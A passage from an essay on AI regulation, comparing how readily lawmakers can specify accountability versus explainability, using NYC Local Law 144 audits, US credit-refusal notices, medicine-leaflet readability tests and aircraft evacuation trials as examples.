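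The deadlines partly support the argument, because they show how quickly a government can specify the outward form of accountability. On 1 January, anyone with access to the contracts will be able to check whether Nvidia has an auditor. By contrast, nobody could tell whether Nvidia had met a deadline for making users understand its systems.

The deadlines also show how little a formal accountability requirement can demand. The auditors are due a month before the standards for the controls they would presumably examine. The companies choose and hire the auditors, so a company could meet the deadline with a lenient one. The commitments behind the deadlines are also voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. A company that missed the date might suffer politically, but regulators can't impose that as a penalty.

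### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, comes closer to having all four parts. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

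The law specifies the calculation. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Like the risk management draft, Local Law 144 specifies the measurement without saying what result is acceptable, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply, although it might still be liable under discrimination law.

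In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked whether employers complied with the law. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, less than 5% of employers in each case.

Most of the missing reports may not be legally required. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition, and they don't have to disclose their decision. Outsiders can't tell an employer who ignores the law from one who has no such tool. The researchers call this null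 compliance. An employer whose audit produced a ratio of 0.5 has an incentive to decide that its recruiters give slightly more weight to the interview than to the tool, and that the law therefore doesn't apply.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined how the city enforces the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

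Relying on complaints works particularly badly for this law because applicants who never received a notice don't know that a tool screened them. The worst violations are therefore the least likely to produce a complaint.

Local Law 144 is good evidence that lawmakers can specify an audit, but also that a specified duty is not necessarily enforceable. The law requires an audit for accountability and a notice for transparency. It defines both precisely, yet the students rarely found either. Under this law, whether a duty served accountability or transparency seems to have mattered much less than the vague scope and the passive regulator.

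The city could fix some of this by requiring employers to file a short statement about every screening tool they use, with a reason for any they consider exempt. The department would then have a list from which to choose cases to inspect, and failing to file would itself be a violation.

### A forum that can read the records

The comptroller's auditors found far more than the department had in the same 32 companies, so the result of an inspection evidently depends on who carries it out. This is a problem for the argument, because accountability also requires a particular person, the forum, to understand something.

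Kroll accepts part of this, warning that records do little for accountability if people ignore them, never see them or fail to act on them. Kroll also observes that many organisations certified as following best practice on security later had data breaches, although the certifiers had presumably checked the items on their lists.

A forum can also misread genuine records. Kroll's example is a computerised lottery. Its rule is simple, since every ticket has the same chance, and anybody can read the program. But the operator can easily run the draw a million times and announce the run in which a friend wins. The log of that run would be accurate. To detect the fraud, the forum needs proof that the operator ran the draw only once. Computer scientists can design a lottery that supplies this proof, but the forum must know to ask for it.

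The benefits office could do something similar without meaning any harm. If it tries 40 versions of its model and tests each on a small sample, one will probably look fair to parents by luck. The office could then file the test report for that version, and a councillor would be reassured by it because every number in it is correct. A statistician would ask how many versions the office had tried, and would want the chosen one tested again on new cases.

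Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that a regulator can hire ten statisticians, train them and give them time, while the office can't do the same for every claimant. The forum is a small professional audience that lawmakers can choose, so its ability to understand varies less than that of claimants, and money can improve it. The difference between accountability and the other principles is therefore real, though it is one of degree.

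The reply works only if somebody pays for the statisticians, and it works less well when the office answers directly to the people it affects. Kroll notes that records can be useful to these people too, in which case designers should plan for that use from the start. A claimant who has to act as the forum needs an explanation they can use, so accountability again depends on what that claimant understands.

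Lawmakers have more control over who must answer for a mistake than over whether a claimant understands a letter. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch because software needed only on the ground failed when it had to store a number that was too large. The direct losses were about $370 million. According to Kroll, the inquiry spread responsibility across several functions, including programmers, designers and testers, and nobody was directly accountable. Each group had concentrated on its own part. Kroll thinks clearer lines of responsibility would probably have led somebody to demand more testing. An agency or a law can draw such lines by naming the person who must answer, regardless of who made the mistake.

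### Reasons for refusing credit

Some transparency duties are as easy to specify as an audit. The AI Act, for example, requires providers to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but that is a single fact that almost anyone can understand. The notices that American lenders send when they refuse credit are a harder test of whether transparency is easy to specify, because they have to give reasons.

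Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and added the right to a statement of reasons in 1976. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and sample forms list common ones. Applicants can sue a lender that breaks these rules.

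According to the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It may also use another method that gives similar results. This addresses a problem in the earlier lending example, where the lender could change its explanation by comparing the applicant with a different person.

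The applicant in that example scored 520 where 600 was needed. With invented averages, the two methods give these results:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 20 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −18 | 42 | −54 | 6 |
| Income | 60 | 78 | 18 | 87 | 27 |

The missed payment is the main reason when the applicant is compared with people who just passed, but income is the main reason when the comparison is with all applicants, because missed payments are common among them. This lender could list all three factors, but with 30 factors, the choice of method could determine which ones the applicant is told about. The commentary narrows the lender's discretion considerably but doesn't remove it.

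The notice can also contain less detail than an applicant might want. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against somebody, and may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Most people will guess that correctly, but an applicant told only "income" won't learn whether they needed another €100 a month or another €2,000.

These notices show that lawmakers can specify explanations. Lawmakers did it by requiring something close to understanding, a short list of true reasons, and accepting that some readers will understand more than others. Such a list is only a stand-in for explainability, as a defender of the four-step argument could object, but a log or an auditor the company picked is also only a stand-in for accountability, and any principle becomes easy to regulate if a stand-in is enough.

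Accountability seems to survive somewhat better than the other principles when lawmakers replace it with items an inspector can check. A named actor, a forum with legal powers and a penalty are parts of accountability itself, so a law that creates them creates some of the accountability relationship. A letter explaining a decision is only a means to understanding, and if nobody understands it, the law hasn't achieved its purpose. The advantage is modest because accountability also includes the forum's questions and judgement, which lawmakers can't write in advance.

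### Rules that test what people can do

Lawmakers can sometimes regulate understanding directly, by requiring a test. EU law requires the leaflet in a box of medicine to reflect consultations with the patients it is for. The European Commission's *Guideline on the readability of the labelling and package leaflet* (2009) suggests giving the leaflet to members of the public and asking them questions about it. For each question, the target is for 90% of readers to find the relevant information and 90% of those to show that they understand it, which comes to 81%, or about 16 of 20 readers.

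The rule specifies the result the text must achieve, without defining a clear sentence or listing words to avoid. The reading test suggested for the claimant's letter, with its pass mark of 80%, works the same way, so a law could require every benefits office to use one.

Aviation has a comparable test of what people can do. To have a large airliner approved, a manufacturer must show that a full load of passengers and crew can leave it within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency. Because people differ greatly in how fast they can get out, the American rules require that in a demonstration with volunteers, at least 40% of the passengers are women and at least 35% are over 50. A regulator could test human oversight of AI similarly, by prescribing a trial with planted errors, a normal workload and a fixed share of newly hired caseworkers, and setting the proportion of errors the caseworkers must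 catch.

Such tests undermine the claim that lawmakers must leave these principles open because people vary. Testing is still possible when readers or caseworkers vary, though it is more expensive because it needs more participants and somebody has to decide who they should be. For the duty to explain, the law would then name the office responsible, require the test, accept the results as proof and fine an office that skipped it. According to the argument, only accountability can have all these parts.

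Such testing has limits. A medicine's leaflet stays much the same for years, but an office may change its model every month and would have to decide which changes call for a new test. Organisations also learn to pass tests, so a supplier could write letters that suit the standard questions, much as teachers can prepare pupils for a known exam. The regulator would have to vary the questions and sometimes choose the readers itself.

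Tests also work less well for reasons that people want to dispute. A test with twenty readers can show that a letter makes clear which data the office used, but not that moving house three times is a good reason to suspect somebody. The regulator can require the office to present that reason to a forum, but the forum will have to judge whether it is a good one.
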